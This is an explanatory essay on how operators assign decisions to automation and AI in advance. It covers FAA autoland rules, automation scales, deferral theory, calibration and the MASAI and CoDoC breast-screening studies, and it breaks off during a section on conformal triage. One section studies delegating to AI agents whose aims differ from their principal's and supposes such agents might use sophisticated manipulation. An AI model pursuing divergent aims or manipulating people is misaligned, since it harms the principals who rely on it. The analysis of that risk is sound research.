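# Can Operators Know in Advance Which Decisions to Hand to AI?

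## What does it mean to assign decisions to a machine in advance?

*Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation roughly as a device or system doing on its own something that a person used to do. Organisations seldom automate a whole job at once. More often, an airline, hospital, carmaker or AI developer decides before a system goes into use which situations it may handle alone, which need a person, and which it must not handle at all. These decisions concern situations that have not yet come up, and they can be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

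Automatic landing in fog is an unusually explicit case. An American airline needs the FAA's permission for it, and the standard text of that permission appears in the FAA's *Removal of All Foreign Procedures and Foreign Airports from OpSpec/MSpec/LOA C059* (2025), a notice to the agency's inspectors. The notice lapsed in June 2026, and the FAA meant to move its contents into a permanent order by then. A crew may not begin the final approach unless the latest reports of runway visual range, the distance a pilot can see along the runway, meet the minimum for that aircraft and type of approach. The two radio beams that mark the path down to the runway, the runway lights and the approach lights must all be working. The crosswind may not exceed 15 knots, or the limit in the aircraft's flight manual if that is lower. Both pilots must have completed the airline's approved training.

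In Category III operations, which are for the poorest visibility, the crew must abandon the landing if either beam fails before touchdown, if the crosswind exceeds the limit, or if the pilot judges that the aircraft cannot touch down safely in the first part of the runway. But an aircraft that can steer itself on the runway may continue once it has settled on the final approach, even if the reported visibility then falls below the minimum.

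The airline is the *operator*, the person or organisation that decides when an automated system may act and is responsible for its use. Human-factors researchers often use the term for the person at the controls, who works under the assignment but did not make it. The listed conditions form a *hand-over rule*, which sets in advance which situations go to the machine. Each class of situations has a *regime*, a standing arrangement for whether the machine, a person or both decide. In dense fog with a light wind, the autopilot may land while the crew monitors. In clear weather, the pilot may land by hand. In dense fog with a 20-knot crosswind, neither may land, and the flight goes to another airport.

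A *mode* is a state of the automated system in which it performs a fixed set of functions and leaves the rest to the person. An autopilot holding altitude is in a different mode from one following the beams to the runway, even though the equipment and the pilots are the same. The mode can fail to match the regime. For example, the rule may give the landing to the machine while the machine is in a mode that does not land the plane.

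A *risk tier* is a level of risk that someone assigns to a system or a use before deployment, and it determines the safeguards required. Aircraft certification uses a similar idea, the *hazard class*, in which the severity of a possible failure determines how rare that failure must be. A manufacturer that follows the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued in May 2026, has to show that a hidden fault that would prevent a safe run along the runway is "extremely improbable". The loss of a steering system that disconnects and leaves the steering to the pilot need only be "improbable".

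### Levels of automation

The most influential scale for dividing decisions between people and computers came from research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels. In the wording that most later writers use, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

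The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important for anyone drawing up a hand-over rule, because a distracted person who does nothing stops the machine at level 5 but lets it act at level 6.

A single number leaves out a good deal, however, because a designer can automate different functions to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four of them: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. During an automatic landing, the aircraft's receivers pick up the beams, and the autopilot works out how far the aircraft has strayed from the path, chooses a correction and moves the controls. All four functions are highly automated, but only for the task of staying on the path. It is still largely up to the crew whether to begin or abandon the approach. A hospital might instead let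 software gather and analyse test results while a doctor makes every decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A pilot who no longer flies the approach has to supervise the autopilot, and supervising can go wrong in different ways from flying.

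It is doubtful how reliable the scales are. Sheridan himself expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously readers had taken the published levels. Critics often object that a one-dimensional scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. In a reply to their colleague Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how people behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions may not match what researchers observe. The scales still provide a good vocabulary for stating an assignment, but they are weak evidence that the assignment is right.

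The same vocabulary is now used for AI agents, programs that plan and act with some independence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator (in the hands-on sense), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It describes how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at each level. The request is for a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. At the second, the two divide the work and the user can take over at any time. At the third, the agent leads and asks the user for advice, and the user may have no direct way of taking control.

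They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day. If they are right, an improvement in a model is not by itself a reason to let it make more decisions, and someone has to choose to do so.

### Products, conditions and single cases

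There are at least three things to classify, and different people classify them at different times, but people speak of classifying "the system" or "the risk" as if there were only one.

| Object | Examples | Who classifies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole product | a landing system, a medical device, an AI model | the maker, often subject to a regulator's approval | before sale or release |
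| A set of conditions | visibility and wind, the roads on which a car may drive itself | the maker and the operator, within what a regulator allows | before use, with later revisions |
| A single case | one approach, one patient | the crew, a nurse or the machine itself | during use, often within minutes |

The coarsest of these methods assigns a whole product to a tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, propose such a scheme for companies that build their own AI agents. The company scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including whether its actions are reversible, how far damage could spread and how sensitive its data are. A single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in the high tier, while the low tier requires a 1 on every dimension. The scheme also averages the scores, but under the printed rules the average never changes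 the result, since an average of 1.5 already implies a 2 or a 3 somewhere. The low tier calls for documentation and audit logs, the middle tier for a kill switch and closer monitoring, and the high tier for validation by outsiders.

Liu and colleagues designed the scheme so that averaging could not hide a single grave risk. This makes the scheme coarse, because an agent that answers a thousand harmless questions and makes one irreversible payment is in the high tier for everything it does.

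Decisions can be divided more finely by specifying the conditions under which the machine may make them. In automated driving, these conditions are called the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times in which a driving system is designed to work. Someone must then be able to tell whether the conditions hold. With single cases, this is the whole task. A triage nurse has a rule, set long before, about which patients may wait, but must still decide what sort of patient is at the desk. Sometimes the machine does this sorting and passes the case to a person instead of deciding it, which is called *deferral* and has its own formal theory.

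The landing rule contains all three objects, one inside another. The FAA approves particular landing systems on particular aircraft types. The airline must confirm that the guidance gives safe landings at the runway in question, and the permission lists the weather and equipment that every such landing needs. On the day, the crew compares the latest reports with the list. An approach is permissible only if the autopilot is certified and that day's conditions meet the list. Much confusion about whether an assignment "worked" arises because people cite success with one object as proof about another.

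### Two errors

An operator can hand over a decision that a person should have made, or withhold one that the machine would have made better. Handing over too much is the more familiar error. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for about a day without stepping in. Withholding too much causes fewer accidents, and nobody investigates the lost benefits. Workers in some paper mills, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Withholding can still do harm, as when a flight is diverted, a patient waits for treatment, or a tired driver keeps driving.

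The standard terms come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, who call over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They note that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99 per cent of emergencies and sounds wrongly in 1 per cent of normal situations, and that one situation in ten thousand is an emergency. About one alarm in a hundred is then genuine. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm is behaving reasonably, but will also ignore it in a real emergency.

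Misuse and disuse are mostly errors of the person at the controls. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces them partly to people not noticing that they can choose between machine and manual control, and partly to people misjudging the value of each option. Parasuraman and Riley call it *abuse* when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving people whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse is an error in the assignment itself, and they say it encourages both misuse and disuse.

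Judging whether either error has occurred requires comparing the machine with an alternative. Under the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, an automatic landing must be at least as safe as an ordinary manual landing by sight. But no pilot can land by sight in dense fog, so the airline's actual alternative is to divert or cancel the flight. An operator who compares the machine with the wrong alternative can make either error even with perfect figures.

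A single outcome also does not show whether a decision was rightly assigned to the machine. The same guidance accepts a probability of up to one in a million that an aircraft will touch down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, so one such landing does not show that the assignment was mistaken. A crosswind limit may likewise be sound even if an aircraft once lands safely above it.

### Three ways an assignment goes wrong

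*Regime misclassification* means treating a situation under the wrong regime. It has three causes: a faulty rule, a changed world or system, and a misread situation.

A rule for assigning decisions to a machine can be wrong from the day it takes effect. Suppose a rule lets crews use the autopilot to land in crosswinds of up to 15 knots, but that limit is too high for a certain type of aircraft. Every crew could read the wind correctly and obey the limit, and some would still give the autopilot landings it could not manage. Makers typically establish the performance of automatic landing systems by simulation, which they check against flight tests. If both left out a certain kind of wind, the limit could be wrong for that wind, and crews could not fix it by following the rule more carefully.

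In the second case, the rule was right at first, but then conditions changed. A software update may alter the system, or the system may encounter cases unlike those its makers built and tested it on, which is known as *distribution shift*. A rule can provide for some changes in advance. Under the FAA's *OpSpec/MSpec/LOA C060, Category (CAT) III Instrument Approach and Landing Operations* (2012), the minimum visual range was 300 feet for an aircraft whose landing and runway-steering systems could both keep working after a fault. If the landing system lost that ability, the minimum at touchdown rose to 600 feet. For AI agents, Liu and colleagues rely on a more general instruction to reassess whenever the agent's capabilities, tools or setting change, which works only if somebody notices the change.

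When someone misreads a situation, they apply a sound, current rule to the wrong facts. A nurse may mistake a heart attack for indigestion, or a pilot may believe that the autopilot is set to land when it is only holding altitude. The pilot's error is an example of *mode confusion*, which means being mistaken about which mode is active or what the active mode does. Certification treats this hazard somewhat separately from the others. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers defines a standard measure of how accurately an aircraft follows its intended path. The measure expressly excludes conceptual errors, such as failing to select the proper mode, though the guidance notes that these may be large. The guidance instead addresses them through design, requiring the system to give an indication or a warning where a pilot could not otherwise tell that a chosen mode had failed to engage.

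Applying the rule on paper to the true facts of the case usually shows what kind of failure occurred. If the rule gives the right regime, somebody misread the situation. If it gives the wrong one, the next question is whether it would have given the right one when the operator adopted it. A crew that knows the crosswind is 20 knots and lands anyway fits none of these categories, because it classified the situation correctly and broke the rule.

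The boundaries are not always clear. A rule that ignored a change its makers could easily have foreseen was arguably faulty from the start. So was a rule that depends on people telling apart two modes that look alike on the display, if they often confuse them. It is natural to say that the pilot misread the situation if one pilot in ten thousand makes this mistake, but if one in ten does, the operator has assigned people a task they cannot do reliably, and the fault lies in the assignment.

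## What would an operator need to know to draw the line correctly?

Statisticians know a short, faultless rule for choosing which decisions to hand to AI, but operators have trouble supplying the quantities it requires.

### When a machine should decline to answer

C. K. Chow, a pattern recognition researcher, published the classic rule in 1970 for when a machine that sorts items into classes should answer and when it should decline. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and c to declining. If the machine's best answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently, when p is greater than 1 − c.

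With c at 0.2, the machine's confidence must be above 80 per cent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether that confidence is 88 or 96 per cent. The rule can therefore work with fairly rough probabilities, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

Few operators consider all mistakes equally bad. Suppose a machine screens patients for a disease, and the operator assigns a loss of 10 to a missed case, 1 to a false alarm and 0.2 to a referral to a doctor. If a patient has a probability q of being ill, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 10q, which is lower than the loss from a referral only if q is below 2 per cent. Declaring the patient ill has an expected loss of 1 − q, which is lower only if q is above 80 per cent. Everyone in between should see the doctor. If both mistakes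 had a loss of 1, the lower limit would be 20 per cent.

The operator has to supply these costs, and often nobody knows them. One method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) works without them by choosing the thresholds that best separate the two classes, though that may not be what the patients need. The same paper notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when the estimates contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and refusals. It got better results on remote-sensing images by using a separate threshold for each class.

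A more basic limitation of Chow's rule for an operator is that the cost c has to cover everything that happens after the machine declines, including any mistake by the person who takes over. If c covers only the trouble of asking that person, the rule assumes they are always right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) therefore treats Chow's rule as a special case of a more general one.

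### Comparing the machine with the person

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the general rule. If the machine's best answer on a given case is right with probability p and the person is right with probability h, the machine should defer when h is at least as large as p, because the person is then no more likely to be wrong. If consulting the person also carries a penalty c, the machine should defer when h − c is larger than p. Setting h to 1 gives Chow's rule again.

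The rule extends easily to cases where some mistakes are worse than others. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) shows that the machine should then defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount. When several experts are available, the case should go to whichever expert or machine is most likely to be right, according to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022).

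Under this rule, who should decide a case depends on the person's accuracy as well as the machine's confidence. A machine that is 70 per cent sure should keep a case that the person would get right only 60 per cent of the time. Even at 95 per cent, it should hand the case over if the person would be right 99 per cent of the time. The common practice of referring every case below a fixed confidence to the person is correct only if the person is about equally accurate on all cases.

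Mozannar and Sontag also show that it can be a mistake to build the machine first and decide afterwards which cases to give it. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the machine can separate classes only with a straight line. The larger group needs either a more complicated boundary or information the machine lacks, but the expert gets every case in it right. A machine trained on all the cases ends up with a compromise that probably works for neither group. A machine trained together with its deferral rule leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the smaller one well, but an operator who buys a finished machine can't train it this way.

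### What the comparison requires

The operator needs estimates of p and h for each case that will actually arrive, before anyone knows the answer. The estimates must also be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about nine in ten cases rated 90 per cent turn out right.

The machine's accuracy is the easier figure to get, because a developer can run the machine on thousands of past cases with known answers. But future cases may differ from past ones. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports tests of deferral systems on medical images with added noise or blur. The systems that had learned when to defer performed badly. In one of them, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes reduced the number of cases it deferred, the opposite of what an operator would expect. Much of the theory does not address this difficulty. *Beyond Augmented-Action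 Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for instance, lists among its limitations that it assumes a fixed mix of cases and that changes in the experts' behaviour would need a further model.

The person's accuracy is harder to measure because it can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. A case that should go to the radiologist at eight may therefore belong with the machine at eleven. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the person's recent right and wrong answers, and in tests with simulated experts it did better than a rule that ignored time. In use, however, such a system can learn about the person only from cases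 that it handed to them and that someone later checked.

The rule can also change the person's accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that standard deferral methods pass on a disproportionate number of rare cases. On a set of chest X-rays where the rare class made up 3.21 per cent of the training images, three methods deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the rare cases but only about a tenth of all cases. The researchers then had 226 people each classify 150 deferred images of galaxies. People whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class than people with a balanced set, whichever class it was. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and doubted their own correct answers, although that part of the analysis was exploratory. The galaxy task needed no expertise, and a radiologist who knows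 what the machine passes on may be less easily misled. Even so, if an operator measures h on ordinary cases before installing a deferral system, the result may not hold for the cases the system defers.

### One rule for unlike cases

Even perfect estimates are of little use to someone who cannot tell which kind of case they are facing. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory around this limit. A driver deciding whether to switch on a self-driving system may not know about a hidden driveway ahead, so they make the same decision for every stretch of road that looks the same. The paper calls a set of situations that a person cannot tell apart a *category*. The person compares the machine's average performance in the category with their own, and hands over either all of it or none. A hand-over rule written in advance has the same limit, since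 it can mention only features that its writers thought of and that somebody can check at the time.

Such a rule can be fragile. Suppose one category contains both common and unusual cases, and nobody can tell them apart on arrival. The machine gets 98 per cent of the common cases right and the person gets 94 per cent. For the unusual cases, the machine gets 60 per cent right and the person gets 90 per cent.

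| Share of unusual cases | Machine right | Person right | Better choice for the whole category | Right if someone could separate the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% | 93.8% | machine | 97.6% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 93.6% | machine | 97.2% |
| 11.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% | either | 97.1% |
| 20% | 90.4% | 93.2% | person | 96.4% |

When 10 per cent of cases are unusual, the operator is right to choose the machine. At 20 per cent, the same choice is wrong and leads to 28 extra mistakes per thousand cases. The machine and the person do equally well overall when about 11.8 per cent of cases are unusual, because the machine's 4-point advantage on common cases then offsets its 30-point disadvantage on unusual ones. The operator could miss this shift, because the machine and the person are each as good at both kinds of case as before, and each case looks the same when it arrives. The change would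 show up only in the outcomes, if someone collects them. The operator also has no recent figures for the person, because every case has been going to the machine.

Suppose the operator had checked 200 past cases before writing the rule and found that 20 were unusual. The true share could easily be between 6 and 14 per cent, so it could fall on either side of the switch at 11.8 per cent. The operator would need about 1,100 cases to tell 10 per cent from 11.8 with reasonable confidence. However, a wrong choice near the switch makes little difference to accuracy. If the true share were 13 per cent, choosing the machine would lower accuracy by only 0.4 points. A large, unnoticed change in the share would do much more damage to accuracy than a small error in the original estimate.

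The switch also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how much the person's time matters. If a mistake on an unusual case is five times as bad as one on a common case, the person becomes the better choice once unusual cases exceed about 2.6 per cent, and the operator who chose the machine at 10 per cent was wrong from the start. If all mistakes are equally bad but each use of the person's time is a fiftieth as bad as a mistake, the switch rises to about 17.6 per cent. Two hospitals with the same machine, equally good doctors and the same patients could therefore both be right to draw the line in different places if they weigh mistakes or doctors' time differently.

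The last column of the table shows that separating the two kinds of case would raise accuracy by about 3 points at either mix, while at 10 per cent the choice between machine and person changes it by only 0.6 points. An operator may therefore gain more by finding an observable sign of an unusual case than by working out more precisely whether the machine or the person is better on average.

### Designing the machine and the line together

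An operator with a finished machine and good figures only has to compare two averages in each category. Designing the machine for its eventual use is much harder, because the best design depends on which categories people will hand over, and that depends on the design.

Greenwood and colleagues illustrate this with sixteen equally likely situations in a four-by-four grid. The person sees only the row and the machine only the column. The right action in each situation is a number, such as the highest price worth paying for an item. The loss is the squared difference between the action taken and the right one.

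| What the person sees | Right actions, by column | Person's average loss | General machine's loss | Specialised machine's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Row 2 | 0, 8, 40, 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| Row 3 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| Row 4 | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

The general machine takes the average right action in each column. A sensible person hands it rows 1, 2 and 4 but keeps row 3, where the answer is always 40, and together they have an average loss of 54.5. Since the machine never gets row 3, its designer can ignore that row when setting its actions. A machine specialised in this way reduces the team's loss to 5.3. Working alone on all sixteen situations, the specialised machine would have a loss of about 268, against 202 for the general one, so a buyer who compared them that way would choose the wrong machine.

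Greenwood and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Finding the best machine amounts to finding the best set of categories for it to serve, and people will then hand over exactly those categories. They also prove that there is no limit to how much worse a team can do with the general machine than with the best one. A company that wants its product used as widely as possible can do equally badly, because winning over one more category may mean performing worse in the others.

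The number of possible sets grows very fast with the number of features a person observes. Six yes-or-no features give 64 categories, which can form about 18 quintillion sets. Greenwood and colleagues show that the problem is *NP-hard*: unless P equals NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method can solve every instance in a time that grows only moderately with the number of situations. This is true even if the designer knows how likely each situation is and what the right action would be. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and they found fast methods for some broad classes of problems. In one class, the right action is a sum of two parts, one depending on what the person sees and the other on what the machine sees, and the person's features vary independently of the machine's. In another, one side sees only a few features that the other does not.

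A designer might instead release a general machine, observe where people use it, redesign it for those uses and repeat. This process always converges, but sometimes on a design that isn't the best. In one small example, it produced a machine that people used in two of four categories, while the best design served one of the other two and took nearly the opposite actions. Greenwood and colleagues simulated the process on a thousand random problems for each of 36 combinations of features. It found the best design in 26 per cent of problems when the person saw six features and the machine saw one, and in 86 per cent when the person saw one and the machine saw six. Its results were usually close to the best possible, at least when both the person and the machine saw several features.

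These results are encouraging for operators who expect to revise an assignment after adoption, but the simulations assume favorable conditions. The mix of situations never changes, the right action is always a simple weighted sum of the features, and people always know whether they or the machine would do better in a category. Real people may also keep a decision because they like being in control or because they distrust algorithms. Greenwood and colleagues can add such habits to their model but do not claim that their results would still hold.

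### Would better calibration solve the problem?

Even a machine with perfectly calibrated estimates of its reliability may fail to ask for help when it should. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats calibration as relative to some way of grouping the cases. In the worked example with 10 per cent unusual cases, rating the machine at 94.2 per cent and the person at 93.6 per cent on every case is perfectly calibrated for the category as a whole. The deferral rule then leaves every case with the machine, including the unusual ones, 40 per cent of which it gets wrong.

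So the grouping has to be fine enough to separate out the cases in which the person is better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated deferral rule achieves the lowest possible error only if its groups mark out exactly those cases. Suppose unusual cases come with slightly blurred images, and the machine can measure blur. It can then report 98 per cent confidence on the sharp images and 60 per cent on the blurred ones, and pass the blurred ones to the person. The optimist is right here. Accuracy rises to 97.2 per cent, and the rule no longer depends on the mix, because the machine should take the common cases and the person the unusual ones whether the unusual ones make up 10 per cent or 20.

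Sometimes only the person can see what makes a case unusual. A doctor who has treated someone for years may notice that the patient is not behaving normally, while the machine has only the scan. The deferral rule has to choose before the doctor looks, so it can use the doctor's average accuracy on scans of that kind but not the doctor's accuracy on this patient. Nalisnick and colleagues show that some avoidable error then remains however well the rule is calibrated, unless the hidden information never changes who would do better. This is awkward for deferral because hidden information is also the main reason to involve a person, who could not outperform a machine that made the best possible use of everything the person knew.

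The optimistic reply therefore holds only if the deferral rule can observe whatever determines who is better, and if the figures stay accurate. Suppose the rule cannot tell unusual cases from the rest. A rating of 94.2 per cent that was accurate when 10 per cent of cases were unusual is almost four points too high when 20 per cent are. Correcting it requires new cases with known answers.

A hospital could avoid the first requirement by having the doctor look at every case and combining the doctor's answer with the machine's. Nalisnick and colleagues find that hidden information poses no basic problem for this approach, although the methods they studied lose some detail from the person's judgement. But it saves the doctor no time, and saving time was often the reason for handing cases over.

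### Agents with aims of their own

Unlike a machine that classifies scans, an AI agent that buys, negotiates or manages something on a person's behalf may pursue aims that differ somewhat from that person's. People often delegate to others who do not quite share their aims, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to delegate to such an AI agent. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

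Delegating every possible decision requires conditions that few people could meet with an employee, let alone an AI system. If the agent shares the person's values, a theorem that Dorst and colleagues published in 2021 shows that the person must have total trust in the agent. This means that whenever the person learns that the agent expects some quantity to reach a certain level, the person must expect it too. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the person would have to agree with the agent's preferences between any two actions after learning exactly what it believed and wanted.

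Delegating a particular kind of decision takes much less to justify. Herrmann and colleagues describe a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and receive that amount, or leave it and get nothing. On her own, she should always open it, which gives her 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two numbers that are not in the box, but his own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability. Across the twelve possible outcomes the paper lists, Alice would receive about 1.92 on average if Bob decided, so she should keep the decision. If Bob wanted exactly what she wants, she would average 2.33. His information therefore raises her average by 0.33, but his different aims lower it by 0.42.

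The difference between an agent's aims and the operator's can grow without causing any loss until it is large enough to change one of the agent's choices. Bob would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent if his payoff from opening the box were 0.9 higher than Alice's, or 1.4 lower. An operator therefore needs to know whether the difference in aims would change the agent's choices in the job at hand, which is a narrower question than whether the agent's aims are right. The answer for one job may not hold for the next.

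The comparison also depends on which options and situations each party would face. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, values and rule for opening boxes, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to those three and two better ones. Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9, so she should delegate to him even if he charges a fee, as long as it is less than the difference. But a wider range of situations and options can also be a reason not to delegate. A more capable agent may get into situations the person would never face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, or may have harmful options the person lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation. Someone who trusted the agent's judgement on every problem might still be right not to delegate if the problems it would face were bad enough.

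Tests on past work are the most natural evidence for an operator to collect, but they can mislead even when the sample is perfectly representative, because the handover itself changes the mix of cases. A company might test an agent on a thousand negotiations its staff have conducted and find that it does better than they did. Once in charge, the agent may negotiate with more parties, for larger sums, or against other automated agents, so its test results may not hold.

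Herrmann and colleagues assume that the operator and the agent both hold coherent beliefs and always maximise expected value, which they admit is rarely true, especially of neural networks. They argue that this assumption strengthens their negative results, since it is hard to justify delegating fully even to an agent whose reasoning is transparent and rational. The assumption gives less support to their positive results, because an operator who cannot work out an agent's aims also cannot tell whether they would change its choices.

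Experience can replace some of this knowledge. A person who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision can delegate some of the time, compare the results, and gradually settle on the better option. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning method found the best policy. But the method learns by sometimes making the wrong choice, and they accept that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise.

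## Do triage rules and risk classes for medical AI hold up in use?

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that a hand-over rule fixed in advance can work in a hospital. Many other tests of such rules have used old records, so no patient's care depended on the rule. Some systems that performed well in their developers' tests did much worse with patients from elsewhere, and doctors can behave differently when they know a machine has returned no answer.

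### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a rule that used a computer program's risk score to determine whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southern Sweden either to this rule or to standard double reading. Transpara, a commercial program, scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious spots on higher-scoring scans.

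If exactly a tenth of scans need two readers, a thousand scans take 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. That is a reduction of 45 per cent, and the actual reduction was 44 per cent.

| | AI score sets the number of readers | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
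| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

An *interval cancer* is one found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The investigators followed the women for two years and published the interval cancer figures in January 2026. These figures are a better test of the rule than the number of cancers found at screening. Radiologists would also find more cancers if a program only made them more suspicious, and some of those cancers would never have caused harm. If the rule had sent the wrong scans to a single reader, some of the cancers that a second reader would have caught should have appeared during those two years.

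The group with the AI score had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from about 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the trial does not show that the rule prevents interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that the rule was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Radiologists correctly cleared about 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

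Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would probably have found some of the rest in a later round, and some may never have needed treatment. Of the 76, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Two years of follow-up cannot show which cancers were detected early and which were diagnosed unnecessarily.

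MASAI is a good candidate for a triage rule that held up in use. The investigators fixed the rule beforehand, tested it on ordinary patients in ordinary clinics, and counted the failures that would have been evidence against it. After the first 80,000 women, they also checked the number of cancers found against a minimum they had set in advance, so they would probably have discovered a badly wrong rule before the trial ended.

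However, the trial compared two whole ways of working. In the AI group, fewer scans got a second reader, but radiologists also had a score and marks on the image to help them. This help may explain more of the extra cancers found than the choice of which scans to read twice, and a different cut-off might have worked as well. The evidence comes from one program, one region and fairly experienced radiologists. The rule was also cautious. It never let the program clear a woman by itself, so a radiologist still had a chance to see a cancer that the program had given a score of 2.

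### Letting the machine decide some cases alone

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers and their partners presented in 2023, decides for each patient whether to use an existing AI model's answer or the clinicians'. It doesn't need access to the model's internals or to the images. Its developers give it a set of past cases, each with the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease.

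From these cases, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each level of the model's score. Typically, the model might do better when its score is very low or very high, and the clinicians might do better in between. CoDoC would then accept the model's answer at both ends of the scale and send the cases in the middle to the clinicians. This applies the comparison of machine and person from the theory of deferral to patients grouped by the model's score. Because CoDoC measures the clinicians' accuracy in the middle group directly, it does not rely on the assumption that clinicians are always more accurate when the model is unsure.

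On British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than two readers and a third who settled their disagreements, while missing the same share of cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent for three of five commercial AI systems, so the benefit depended on which system a clinic used.

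All of these figures come from retrospective data. The researchers took answers that clinicians had already given and calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had used some of them and ignored the rest. The rule did not affect any radiologist's work or any woman's care. CoDoC would save more work than the MASAI approach partly because it removes the radiologist altogether from many cases, but no radiologist could then catch a wrong score in those cases. A hospital would need a trial like MASAI before it could treat the two results as equally strong.

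### A guarantee with a condition

In 2024, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed *conformal triage*, a method that gives a hospital a statistical guarantee about its own patients. The hospital starts with any AI model that produces a risk score and collects a *calibration set*, a sample of its own recent cases with known answers. The method uses this sample to choose two cut-off scores. It labels patients below the lower cut-off low-risk and those above the upper one high-risk, and sends those in between to a clinician as uncertain.

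The guarantee covers the low-risk and high-risk groups. For the low-risk group, the hospital chooses an acceptable share of sick patients, say 1 per cent, and a confidence level, say 95 per cent. The method then finds a cut-off such that, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than 1 per cent of the patients below it are sick. It sets the high-risk cut-off in the same way, to limit the share of healthy patients above it. If the model is poor, the guarantee still holds, but more patients end up in the uncertain group.

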